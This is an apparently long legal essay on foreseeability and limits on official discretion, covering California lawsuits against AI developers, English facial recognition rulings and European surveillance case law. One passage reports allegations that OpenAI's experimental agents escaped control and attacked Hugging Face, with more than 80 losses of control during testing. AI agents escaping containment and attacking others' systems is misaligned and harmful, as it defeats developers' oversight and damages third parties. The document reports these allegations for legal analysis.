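On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and lets private organisations sue in some circumstances. Although the claimants are private, an injunction would be an act of the state, as the ban on the *Sunday Times* article was.

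According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint calls five practices unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks, or a superintelligence that surpasses them
- deploying models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain

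The duty is easiest to predict for hacking. The word "unlawful" in the Californian statute covers breaches of other laws, including well-known laws against breaking into computers. Those laws generally require intent or knowledge, so a court would have to decide whether a developer intends what its agent does. That question is new, but under *Sanchez* novelty alone would not make the answer unforeseeable.

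No statute forbids developing superintelligence, so to challenge it the claimants probably have to rely on the word "unfair" or on the old law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms the health or comfort of a considerable number of people. California's appeal courts have long disagreed about how to define "unfair" in consumer cases, and the state's supreme court has not settled the matter. The lower courts also disagreed in *Cantoni*, but the highest court in that case had been consistent for three decades.

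The claimants' best reply is that the companies predicted the danger themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites a stock market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Under *Cantoni*, professionals are expected to take special care over the risks of their trade, and few trades have described their risks in such stark terms. But a company can foresee a harm without foreseeing a legal duty to stop work. California's legislature had considered catastrophic risk in SB 53 and required developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. A careful lawyer who read that Act would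 have concluded that developers could keep building models.

By November 2026 the suit itself was not very surprising. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and in September it asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to slow down. A developer may therefore be sued both for continuing its work and for agreeing with its rivals to slow down.

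The likely type of sanction is clear, because private claimants under this law can seek injunctions and restitution but not damages. The terms of an injunction are much less clear. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the claimants want to ban each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best on the day they sued, and to stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out research on more capable ones. But a new model might be better at coding and worse at biology, and the companies would need to know whether it was "more capable". An order that used only that phrase would have much the same defect as the order to be of good behaviour. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an American appeals court threw out an order requiring a laboratory to make its data security "reasonable", because the order did not specify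 what the laboratory had to do. A judge in San Francisco could avoid this by naming particular tests and scores, but would then have to invent a regulatory standard that no legislature has adopted.

Three days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a narrower case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He sued OpenAI under the same statute and public nuisance law, but over particular events. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, but missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

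If these allegations are true, a well-advised developer could have predicted the claim. Businesses have long known that they must not mislead the public about safety, and that they may be held liable for damage their experiments do to strangers. Both suits use the same broad statute, but Bonta's is far more foreseeable because it applies familiar duties to particular events.

### How a broad clause becomes predictable

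The definition of a medicine in *Cantoni* was vague, but a court with the final say had given it a stable meaning that a new health minister could not change by announcing a different policy. Section 5 is partly similar, because judges have interpreted it for decades and rulings such as *Wyndham* remain valid when the FTC's leadership changes. But most FTC cases end in settlements, which show what the agency wanted and not necessarily what the statute requires. New leaders can adopt a different theory without first persuading a judge. A practical check is whether a lawyer could advise a client about the clause without knowing who runs the agency.

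Data protection law does fairly well on this check, since national regulators are independent of their governments and courts review their decisions. But no court has yet ruled on the substance of a fine like OpenAI's. The Californian suits will produce reasoned rulings if they go far enough, though too late to guide the first company sued.

A series of published decisions doesn't always make the law clearer. Husovec, Grote and colleagues argue in *Grand confusion after Sanchez v. France* that *Sanchez* made the European Court's earlier test for liability over other people's online comments "absolutely unpredictable". Unless judges explain how a new result fits the previous ones, additional decisions won't help lawyers give better advice.

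Governments often object that precise rules go out of date. The objection is serious for AI, as California's threshold of 10^26 operations showed. The French government similarly argued in *Cantoni* that a complete list of medicines would never match reality, because there were thousands of products and their number changed almost daily.

A statute can stay general if officials and courts supply the detail in a form they can update. The 2019 opinion on changes of lead authority supplied such detail for the GDPR, and it helped a company defeat a regulator. France's Constitutional Council made the 1982 law considerably clearer, without changing its text, when it ruled in 2011 that a website administrator could not be liable as a producer solely for comments he had not known about.

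A *safe harbour* is a promise that conduct meeting stated conditions will not break the rule, and it can be even more useful to a developer. The FTC's remarks on disclosure come close to one, but the agency wrote only that a company "may be able to" avoid deception through disclosure. A proper safe harbour would specify what disclosure is enough and protect companies that relied on it.

That protection is essential because officials can change guidance as easily as they issue it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted against its own published opinions on remote access. An agency that changes its interpretation should publish the new one first, explain it, and apply it only to later conduct. Safe harbours also have a drawback, because some developers will do exactly what the conditions require while their models acquire abilities that the drafters did not have in mind. Regulators can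 limit this problem by giving each safe harbour an expiry date.

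## Limits on discretion: the English facial recognition cases

Guidance can limit how officials use a broad power, as well as warn the public what to expect. Police in England and Wales depend on such guidance for live facial recognition, because no statute specifically governs it. Their cameras scan faces in a public place, and software compares each face with a *watchlist* of people the police want to find. The police lost in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (Court of Appeal, 2020) but won in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026). Both forces relied on the same legal powers, but the Metropolitan Police had written a much more detailed policy.

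### What makes a power arbitrary

In human rights law, a power is arbitrary if its use depends on the official's own wishes rather than on a rule. Lord Bingham, a senior British judge, described arbitrariness in 2006 as officials acting on "whim, caprice, malice, predilection", or for a purpose other than the one the power was meant for. In *Gallagher* (2019), a UK Supreme Court case about criminal records, Lord Sumption wrote that a power's scope must not be "in practice dependent on the will of those who apply it".

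Whether a law is arbitrary is a separate question from how broad it is. A law that required the police to photograph everybody who enters an airport would be very broad, but officers would have no choice about whom to photograph, and travellers would know to expect it. It might be disproportionate, but it would not be arbitrary. A law that let each officer photograph three people a day would be much narrower, but it would be arbitrary if officers could choose anyone they liked.

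British and European judges disagreed about this in a case on stop and search. In September 2003 London police stopped Kevin Gillan, a student on his way to protest against an arms fair, and Pennie Quinton, a journalist there to film the protest. Officers searched them both under the Terrorism Act 2000 and found nothing connected with terrorism. The Act let a senior officer authorise searches across an area for up to 28 days if he considered this "expedient" for preventing terrorism. A minister had to confirm the authorisation within 48 hours. Any officer in the area could then search anybody for things terrorists might use, without suspecting that person of anything.

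The House of Lords accepted the power in 2006, in the judgment that contains Lord Bingham's definition. He thought the Act and a public code defined the power quite precisely, and that people could sue an officer who misused it. He explained that officers did not need grounds for suspicion because such a requirement might make them hesitate to search somebody they suspected but could not prove a case against. He did not expect them to waste time on people who were obviously not terrorists.

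In *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously disagreed. "Expedient" meant no more than helpful. The limits on time and place had done little to restrain the police, who had continuously renewed an authorisation for the whole of London since the power came into force. The code covered how to carry out a search but not whom to choose, so officers could act on a "hunch" or "professional intuition". Recorded searches rose from 33,177 in 2004/5 to 117,278 in 2007/8. Because officers needed no reason for choosing somebody, a court could not review whether the choice was justified.

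English judges still use Lord Bingham's definition. In applying it, he relied on what a sensible officer would do, while the European Court considered what the law would let a careless or prejudiced one do. Parliament later replaced the power with a narrower one, which requires a senior officer to suspect that an act of terrorism will take place and to consider the searches necessary.

A power to search people without individual suspicion can still pass the test. In *Roberts* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld one that let police search for knives and other weapons. A senior officer needed a reasonable belief, supported by evidence, that the power was necessary. The power covered a defined area for a limited period, and officers had to record the grounds and explain each search to the person they stopped.

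### Common-law powers and the South Wales policy

Edward Bridges was in Cardiff twice while South Wales Police were using facial recognition, in December 2017 and March 2018 (Deka Chambers, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable South Wales Police*, 2020). He was not on a watchlist, and officers did not stop him. He lost in the High Court in 2019 and appealed.

The police had no facial recognition statute, so they relied mainly on the common law. Police officers have a duty to prevent and detect crime, and judges have long held that this duty gives them the power to collect, store and use information, including photographs. The power does not cover "intrusive methods", such as entering a home or taking a DNA swab, for which the police need a statute. The High Court decided that a camera is not intrusive in this physical sense. It also found that the police could compile watchlists, partly under statutory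 powers over people they have arrested. Nobody challenged this analysis in the Court of Appeal.

This common-law power is a firmer basis than the Crown's ordinary capacity to do what any private person may do, because it is tied to a public duty. But the physical test suits AI badly, because software can turn a face into a *biometric template*, a set of numbers that identifies a person much as a fingerprint does, without anyone touching them.

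The Court of Appeal dealt with this problem by asking for more detailed rules, because the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise the law behind it has to be. It treated facial recognition as more intrusive than keeping ordinary police photographs but less intrusive than keeping fingerprints or DNA. The technology was new, processed sensitive data automatically, and captured huge numbers of people who were of no interest to the police.

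By that standard, the South Wales rules were inadequate in two respects. Some watchlist categories were clear enough, such as suspects and people wanted on a warrant, but another, "other persons where intelligence is required", could include almost anybody. None of the force's documents set criteria for where the cameras could go. Data protection law required each use to be necessary for law enforcement, but that requirement did not fix either problem. The judges approved of one safeguard, which they called crucial: the system automatically and almost immediately deleted the data of anybody it did not match.

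Bridges won on two further points, according to *Police use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful* (Tomlinson, 2020). The force had not properly assessed the effect on data protection, and it had not complied with the *public sector equality duty*, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics such as race and sex. But he failed to show that the scanning was disproportionate. The judges thought its effect on him was negligible, and that scanning many other people did not give that effect more weight.

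### London's 2024 policy

On 23 February 2024, facial recognition cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, who volunteers to keep young people out of gangs, with his brother. The brother was wanted for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and they threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, went to court that May.

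In June the Metropolitan Police asked to pause the case while it reviewed its policy, and accepted that parts of it were unclear. Big Brother Watch credits the legal action with bringing about change, although the force had already decided in March to review the policy. The new policy took effect on 11 September 2024. The claimants then dropped their challenge to the old policy, and Thompson received a settlement, so no court has ruled on the policy that applied when the police stopped him.

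The new policy allows live facial recognition for three purposes only:

- *Hotspots*, which are small areas with high or fast-rising crime, or places where missing people are likely to be.
- *Protective security*, at critical infrastructure or at public events where intelligence points to a likely threat. The police used the cameras at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 and at Heathrow Airport that November.
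- *Specific intelligence* that a particular person who qualifies for a watchlist is likely to be at a particular place.

The purpose determines who can be on the watchlist. At a crime hotspot, the local police can list people they reasonably suspect of the main types of offence in that area. They can add people suspected of serious crime, people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders, and offenders under special supervision to protect the public. If the police have specific intelligence, they can also list missing or vulnerable people and some victims of serious crime.

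The purpose also determines where police can place cameras. A crime hotspot is roughly 300 to 500 metres across and must be in the top quarter for the local command area, either for its crime rate or for how fast crime is rising. Police can place cameras in the hotspot or on access routes within about 300 metres.

An officer who wants to use the cameras applies in writing, with assessments of the effect on the community, on equality and on data protection. A senior officer then judges proportionality by asking in turn whether the cameras are likely to achieve the purpose, whether something less intrusive would work, and whether the benefit justifies the interference. The senior officer should refuse if a less intrusive method would work. The policy also gives examples, such as the greater privacy that people expect near a clinic or a school, and the risk of deterring people from a protest.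 The police normally announce each use in advance and put up signs. Officers are not supposed to arrest somebody on the basis of an alert alone.

| | South Wales Police, 2017–18 | Metropolitan Police, from September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Common law, with statutory powers over people arrested | The same |
| Purpose | Any proper law enforcement purpose | Hotspots, protective security or specific intelligence |
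| Watchlist | Some clear categories, plus "other persons where intelligence is required" | A list of categories for each purpose |
| Location | No criteria | Rules for each purpose, with distances |
| Data of unmatched people | Automatic deletion, almost at once | The same |
| Result in court | Breach of the right to privacy | No breach |

### The dispute over "operational experience"

The claimants directed most of their argument at crime hotspots, which the police can identify from crime data "and/or" intelligence "and/or" operational experience. They said operational experience was too subjective, and it sounds rather like the "professional intuition" in *Gillan*.

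The High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey, disagreed because the experience has to show a specific fact, that an area is in the top quarter for crime. They also accepted that the phrase means what the force as a whole knows about policing London, not one officer's instinct. The public would expect the police to use that knowledge, and no policy could list everything it might include.

This is mostly convincing, because an officer must write down why an area qualifies and persuade a superior, which gives a court something to review. But the policy's wording is looser than the practice. A police witness explained that the force divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons and scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and how many days they occurred on, which is a good safeguard against arbitrary choices. The policy, as the judges quoted it, does not mention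 hexagons or scores, and its "and/or" seems to allow a hotspot based on experience alone. The policy could easily have required crime data in every case.

The claimants also relied on Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, who calculated that the hotspot rules would allow cameras in 85% of London, or 62% counting only roads and paths. The judges refused to admit his reports because the area a policy covers has no inherent connection with its lawfulness. They accepted police evidence that busy places such as Tower Bridge and the Tate Modern did not qualify as hotspots, while a much quieter spot in Thornton Heath did.

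They were right to distinguish breadth from arbitrariness. Still, coverage was relevant in *Gillan*, where the geographical limit did little to restrict the power because it never excluded any part of London. London's camera policy is more restrictive, since it excludes some of the city even on Utley's higher figure and requires a separate justification for each use. But the police compare each area only with others in the same command area, so even the safest parts of London have hotspots.

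The judges' reasoning is weakest on the watchlists. A hotspot watchlist can include people with no connection to the area, such as anybody wanted by the courts. The judges thought the extra names caused no more intrusion for innocent passers-by. Test results in their own judgment suggest that a longer list does affect passers-by, because it increases the risk of a false match. The National Physical Laboratory found about one false match per 6,000 faces with a watchlist of 10,000 names, and one per 60,000 with a list of 1,000. The force's lists in 2023 and 2024 had between about 10,000 and 17,000 names. It has since made the matching stricter, and counted only 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025, so the practical risk is now small.

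### What the judges were not asked

The claimants accepted that the police had the power to use facial recognition, so the High Court did not reconsider whether the common law is a sufficient basis for it. The claimants also did not argue that the policy or any use of the cameras was disproportionate, and they did not rely on the equality duty, although it had helped Bridges win.

On the media law blog Inforrm, the legal scholar William Page calls the last omission a missed opportunity. The judges accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could lack the quality of law, but said the claimants had only "faintly asserted" that this one did. A police witness said the laboratory's tests found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race or gender, and nobody disputed this. But even if the software is equally accurate for all groups, the police could still put cameras disproportionately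 in areas where ethnic minorities live.

The ruling therefore establishes that London's policy is clear enough, but not that London needs the cameras. Big Brother Watch says the cameras scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025. A future claimant could accept the whole judgment and still argue that this is excessive, though the ruling on proportionality in *Bridges* would be an obstacle.

The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras, which they regarded as speculation. But SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported in June that the force would put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people had passed such cameras, and the police had made 173 arrests. Akiko Hart, the director of Liberty, told the local newspaper that the police should pause until there is a law (Foot, 2026,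 *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*). The policy's rules on purpose and location can apply to fixed cameras. But the policy was written mainly for temporary operations, and the proportionality assessment means less if officers repeat it every day for the same street.

### A policy that its author can rewrite

The two rulings let a police force fix an overly broad power by writing its own rules. This can be reconciled with *Khan*, where Home Office guidelines on hidden microphones did not count as law because they were neither binding nor directly accessible to the public. A police force can publish its policy, and English courts normally make public bodies follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to, a rule applied against the Home Office in *Lumba*.

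There is a good practical case for allowing this. The Metropolitan Police replaced its policy within six months of deciding to review it, far faster than Parliament usually legislates. Police officers know more than legislators about how the cameras work and can correct a rule that works badly. The Court of Appeal also accepted in *Bridges* that rules can be local, and deliberately avoided prescribing their content.

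However, the force can loosen its policy as easily as it tightened it. It could change the top quarter to the top half, or add a fourth purpose, without asking Parliament. In *Malone*, uncertainty about which rules ministers could change counted against the government. There is no such uncertainty about a policy the force wrote itself, but this offers little reassurance because the force can change all of it.

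The police would have to publish a looser policy, and people could challenge it. But the test in the 2026 case concerns clarity, and a policy that plainly allowed cameras on every street in London might pass because everybody would know what to expect. Only a challenge to proportionality could then stop the police, and claimants would have to bring it after the cameras were already in use. Rules that the police write for themselves can therefore reduce vagueness reasonably well, but they are a poor safeguard against overreach. Some lawyers go further and argue that only a legislature should authorise such uses.

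### The appeal and the planned statute

Thompson intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch is raising money for it. There appears to have been no hearing yet.

New legislation may supersede the case. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) ran from December 2025 to February 2026. William Webster, the independent Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, replied in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026) that the new law must include a meaningful system of regulation.

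The government announced its plans on 4 November 2026, about six months later than it had promised. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) concedes that the existing legal requirements are a "vast patchwork". A new law would require the police to use facial recognition proportionately and on the basis of intelligence. An independent watchdog would advise on standards and could seek a court injunction to stop a force that did not comply. The government would write a binding code of practice in consultation with the watchdog, and the police could use only technology that had passed independent tests for bias. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government plans to legislate through the Police Reform Bill. The Home Office's announcement gave no timetable.

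The watchdog and the code would largely meet the objection about self-made rules, because a force could no longer relax the basic standards by itself. The limit on location is weaker. According to the announcement, the police could use the cameras only when they believe wanted people "could be present" in an area. With more than 10,000 names on a watchlist, somebody on it could be present almost anywhere in London. In 2019, Bridges's lawyers proposed requiring a reasonable suspicion or real probability that wanted people would be there, but the courts did not consider this stricter condition necessary.

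### What an AI oversight body would have to publish

An AI oversight body that wanted to follow London's example would first need a legal power, because the police duty to prevent crime does not belong to a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The AI clause that ministers added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October could supply one. How much detail a policy under such a power would need is uncertain. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Lessons For AI Use By Public Authorities In Divisional Court's Decision* (2026), points out that the ruling leaves open how general a framework can be, but concludes that public bodies must do more than pay lip service to human rights. On the judges' reasoning, a policy for inspecting or restricting frontier models would probably need:

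- a closed list of purposes, such as investigating a reported incident, and a rule against acting for any other purpose
- objective criteria for which developers and models it covers, without a leftover category like the one in South Wales
- a connection between the purpose and the measure, so that a worry about cyberattacks leads to tests of hacking ability and not to a search of all the company's records
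- a written application, and a decision by a senior official who records the reasons
- practical guidance on proportionality, which covers customers who would lose access, the developer's trade secrets, and whether fixing a flaw would do instead of withdrawing the model
- a specific question for experts to answer, for example whether a model can find unknown software flaws without skilled help, and not simply whether they consider it dangerous
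- rules on who can use the developer's model and data, and when officials must delete their copies
- publication of the policy in language that binds officials, with notice to the companies affected

More intrusive powers would need more detailed rules. Fairly simple rules are enough for requesting a developer's safety tests. Inspectors would need much more precise rules to read customers' conversations with a model, and they could not rely on the openness that helped the London police unless those customers knew about the inspections.

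## Why covert and large-scale analysis needs more detailed law

London's police usually announce their facial recognition operations and put up signs, so people who object can avoid the cameras or go to court. People can't avoid or challenge a search of police files that they never hear of. European courts therefore require more detailed law when a measure is secret, and also when it reveals a lot about a person or covers many people who have given the police no reason to look at them.

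### The sliding scale

Court rulings fall into a rough order by how detailed the law must be, though no court has published a formal scale. In *Uzun*, a fairly short clause was enough to authorise tracking a car. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal required more detail because it placed facial recognition between ordinary police photographs and fingerprints. Secret interception of calls and messages needs some of the most detailed rules.

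In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that the intrusion grows at each stage of a mass interception operation. It is fairly slight when a computer collects messages and immediately discards most of them. The need for safeguards is greatest at the final stage, when officials analyse information about a particular person. An AI model could carry out that stage for everybody in a database at once.

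When officials act in secret, the law has to make the conditions for using a power foreseeable, rather than each use of it. As *Malone* recognised, suspects must not know when the police will listen to their calls.

Secrecy also makes it harder for courts to clarify vague laws, which they usually do by deciding cases. French courts had three decades of prosecutions in which to settle what counted as a medicine. But people seldom learn that the police have analysed their data, so they seldom sue, and judges get little chance to clarify the power. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave this as a reason for requiring the police to publish the criteria they use.

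In secret surveillance cases, the European Court of Human Rights usually examines lawfulness and necessity together. The law itself must ensure that officials use the power only when necessary, because the people affected cannot object.

### From six safeguards to eight

Gabriele Weber, a German journalist living in Uruguay, and Cesar Saravia, who took telephone messages for her, challenged a German surveillance statute that legislators had widened in 1994. The widened statute let the foreign intelligence service scan international calls for catchwords linked to dangers such as terrorism and drug smuggling.

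In *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights drew on its earlier rulings to list six things that a law on interception must contain: the kinds of offence that can justify interception, the categories of people it can affect, a limit on how long it can last, a procedure for examining, using and storing the material, precautions for passing the material on, and rules on when officials may or must destroy it.

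The judges rejected the complaint against Germany as manifestly ill-founded. The statute contained all the minimum safeguards. For example, officials had to check every six months whether they still needed the data, and had to record its destruction. The case shows that a government can write detailed rules about secret surveillance and still carry it out.

*Big Brother Watch* concerned a British system that Edward Snowden had exposed. The intelligence agency GCHQ intercepted whole streams of international communications and searched them with *selectors*, such as a person's email address. The judges accepted that the first two safeguards from *Weber* did not fit this kind of surveillance well, since its purpose is often to discover threats before there is a suspect or an offence. They therefore adapted the list. According to *Big Brother Watch*, domestic law must clearly define:

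1. the grounds for authorising bulk interception
2. the circumstances in which officials may intercept an individual's communications
3. the procedure for authorisation
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
5. the precautions for passing it to others
6. the limits on interception and storage, and the rules on destroying material
7. supervision by an independent authority, with powers to deal with breaches
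8. independent review afterwards, also with powers to deal with breaches

The judges weigh these points together, so strong safeguards can make up for fairly wide grounds. The British system had some strengths. Parliament had approved a public code of practice, analysts had to explain in writing why each new selector was necessary, and an independent commissioner audited their explanations and was impressed by them.

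The court still ruled unanimously against the United Kingdom on this part of the case. A minister approved the warrants, not a body independent of the government. Warrant applications did not have to identify even the categories of selectors that analysts would use, and analysts did not need prior internal approval for selectors linked to a particular person.

### What *Zakharov* adds on independent control

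A state can have a good authorisation procedure on paper but no way to make officials follow it. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the editor-in-chief of a publishing company complained that Russian mobile networks had to install equipment that gave the security service direct access to their customers' calls. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of his right to privacy, although he could not prove that anybody had listened to his calls.

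Russian law required a judge's permission for interception. But officials did not have to show that permission to the network operator, and the rules prohibited the equipment from logging interceptions. Officials could therefore listen without permission and without leaving a record. The judges who gave permission often did not see the evidence behind a request, and the prosecutors who supervised the system were not sufficiently independent.

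Authorisation protects people only if somebody outside the service can check whether officials obtained it. This is especially difficult when a police force runs an AI model on its own computers, because no outside company is involved that could ask to see a warrant, as a telephone company could for a wiretap. The force would need a technical barrier that blocks unauthorised searches and a log that its own staff cannot alter.

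*Big Brother Watch* restates the reasoning behind *Zakharov*. People cannot defend themselves while surveillance is secret, so an independent body, ideally a judge, has to protect their interests. Afterwards, the state must either notify them or let anyone who suspects surveillance bring a complaint. For bulk interception, the court accepted authorisation by a body other than a court if it is independent of the government.

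### The German ruling on police databases

Interception gives the state new information, but software can also draw new conclusions from information the state already has. In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis platform from the American company Palantir, and named its version hessenDATA. The platform combined data the police had kept in separate systems. Hesse argued that poor information sharing had hampered the investigation of a series of murders by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group.

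In 2018 Hesse's parliament passed a law specifically for the platform, and Hamburg copied much of it in 2019. The laws let the police analyse stored data in "justified individual cases", either to avert a danger or as a precaution against serious crime. By late 2022, 2,099 people in Hesse had access to the platform. The police used it in about 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them precautionary.

On 16 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court held that both laws were unconstitutional to the extent that they allowed precautionary analysis. It struck down Hamburg's provision, which the police had never used, and let Hesse's remain in force until the end of September under strict conditions.

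The judges treated automated analysis as a separate interference, which needs its own justification even if the police collected the data lawfully. Such analysis can produce a profile of a person's movements, habits and relationships that no officer could compile by hand. It can also cast suspicion on people who have done nothing wrong. Hesse's platform automatically included the police's case files, which contain data on witnesses, people who report crimes and people involved in traffic accidents. When the judges asked how the police would exclude irrelevant people, the interior ministry replied that nobody in the files was "uninvolved" in the police sense.

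An intrusion this serious requires an *identifiable danger* to something as important as life, liberty or the security of the state. Specific facts, not just general experience, must indicate what kind of incident might happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and roughly who will be involved.

A legislature can let the police act earlier, but only if it makes the analysis much less intrusive. The statute itself must then set the basic limits on which datasets and methods the police can use, and expressly exclude self-learning systems. The police can add technical details if the statute requires them to document and publish those details. If there is an identifiable danger, the ruling allows the police to use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards.

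The judges also assessed the laws by what they allowed, not by what the police were doing. Hamburg's legislators had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to signal that they did not want self-learning software, but the court found no significant difference between the two words. It also dismissed the argument that current technology could not do everything the laws permitted.

This reasoning matters for frontier models because a police force can replace its software without any change in the law. A clause that legislators wrote for keyword searches may also cover a model that analyses every witness statement and infers who might belong to a gang. Under the German approach, a court would have to consider the model's use even if the police had so far run only keyword searches.

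### Criteria that people set in advance

The EU's Passenger Name Record Directive of 2016 requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to a national unit, which screens it for possible links to terrorism and serious crime. The unit can compare the data with "relevant databases" or with "pre-determined criteria". A Belgian human rights group challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive.

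In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly. The court found the phrase "relevant databases" too vague, because it could have allowed officials to mine intelligence files for a detailed profile of anyone who took a flight. It therefore limited officials to databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have placed under alert.

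The judges also excluded self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight they give each one, without human intervention or review. One reason was the wording, since criteria that change during the process are not "pre-determined". The other was that nobody might be able to understand why such a system had flagged a passenger, in which case officials could not check the result properly and the passenger could not effectively challenge it in court.

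That check is essential because the screening makes many mistakes. In 2018 and 2019, officials who reviewed the matches by hand found that at least five out of six of the people flagged should not have been. The court required officials to review every match individually, using clear criteria, and to keep records. They do not necessarily have to show a passenger the criteria during the administrative procedure, but the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work.

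A police force could argue that a frontier model is not self-learning if its weights stay fixed while officers use it. This only partly answers the objection, because the model may still choose the search criteria. An officer who asks for every passenger who booked within a day of departure and paid in cash has set the criteria, but an officer who asks who looks like a trafficker leaves that choice to the model, which may choose different criteria the next day. The model can give reasons, but they may not match the process that produced its answer.

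The ruling interprets one directive, so it does not ban self-learning AI from all police work. But the court based its concern about unexplained results on the right to an effective remedy, which also applies elsewhere in EU law.

### A general power in Moscow and a dedicated statute in The Hague

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a jailed protester. The police found pictures of him on Telegram and identified him in less than two days. A few days later they arrested him on the underground, and a court fined him for demonstrating without giving notice.

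In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights inferred that the police had used facial recognition. The Russian government would not say whether they had, and Russian law did not require the police to record its use. Without the court's inference, the lack of records would have protected the government from the complaint.

The judges accepted that general powers to investigate offences, together with a decree on cameras in the underground, gave the police a legal basis. But they had "strong doubts" about the quality of that legal basis. Russian law allowed the use of biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", which could cover any court case. It did not limit the purposes of facial recognition or the people the police could look for, and the government did not point to any rules on authorisation, supervision or remedies.

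However, the court found a breach on a different ground, that using such an intrusive technology against a peaceful lone protester was not necessary. *Glukhin* is therefore strong guidance on what the law should contain, but not quite a ruling that a general power can never be enough. Cocito's *Glukhin v. Russia* (2024) likewise concludes that the judgment leaves room for facial recognition if there are detailed rules and adequate safeguards. In guidelines that the judgment quotes, the European Data Protection Board takes the stricter view that most police uses of facial recognition require a dedicated law describing the use precisely.

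The Netherlands had a dedicated law for SyRI, a system for detecting benefit, tax and labour fraud. The law let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of data, including data on people's work, debts, housing and benefits. Software then searched the data for signs of fraud and produced reports on people who seemed worth investigating. The authorities used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that this law breached the right to privacy. The law set out the system's purpose, the categories of data and how long officials could keep the results. But the government would not reveal the risk indicators or how the model worked, because it feared that fraudsters would adapt. It also did not have to tell people that the system had flagged them. The judges could not check whether the software was accurate or whether it disadvantaged people because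 they were poor or had a migrant background.

The government said that SyRI did not use self-learning methods, but the judges could not verify this, and the law did not rule them out. The judges did not decide whether the law was accessible and foreseeable enough, because they found its safeguards too weak in any case. The government did not appeal.

A statute that lists the data but leaves the method secret is not enough for a system like SyRI that affects many people. SyRI's failure does not mean, however, that a government must publish every fraud indicator. *Ligue des droits humains* suggests a compromise, in which people learn how the system works and a court can examine the details.

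### Legislation and rulings since 2023

In *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, Bäuerle (2026) reports that German legislatures responded to the 2023 ruling with a wave of new laws on police data analysis. Two of these laws already face constitutional complaints, but the Federal Constitutional Court does not appear to have ruled on the complaints yet. Bäuerle notes that the court had reviewed the security services' information powers in nearly three dozen earlier cases, and that in 2023 it again asked for better rules without rejecting the tool completely.

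The new laws may not do what the court asked. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, argue that legislators have done little to limit the datasets, which is the simplest way to reduce the intrusion. The federal government also wants to let the Federal Criminal Police and the Federal Police carry out such analysis. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that the bills leave open important questions about discrimination, human control and remedies.

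Pfeffer (2026) explains in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that the EU's AI Act will add some requirements for police analysis tools from December 2027, since they usually count as high-risk AI. The police will still need a national statute that authorises the analysis.

In a related ruling from June 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the police may not use spyware to read a suspect's messages if the offence carries a maximum sentence of three years or less. This confirms that a very intrusive secret method requires a serious offence, but it does not settle how the police may analyse data they already have. The 2026 ruling on London's facial recognition policy, which concerned cameras that the police normally announce, does not settle this either.

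### A frontier model in the police files

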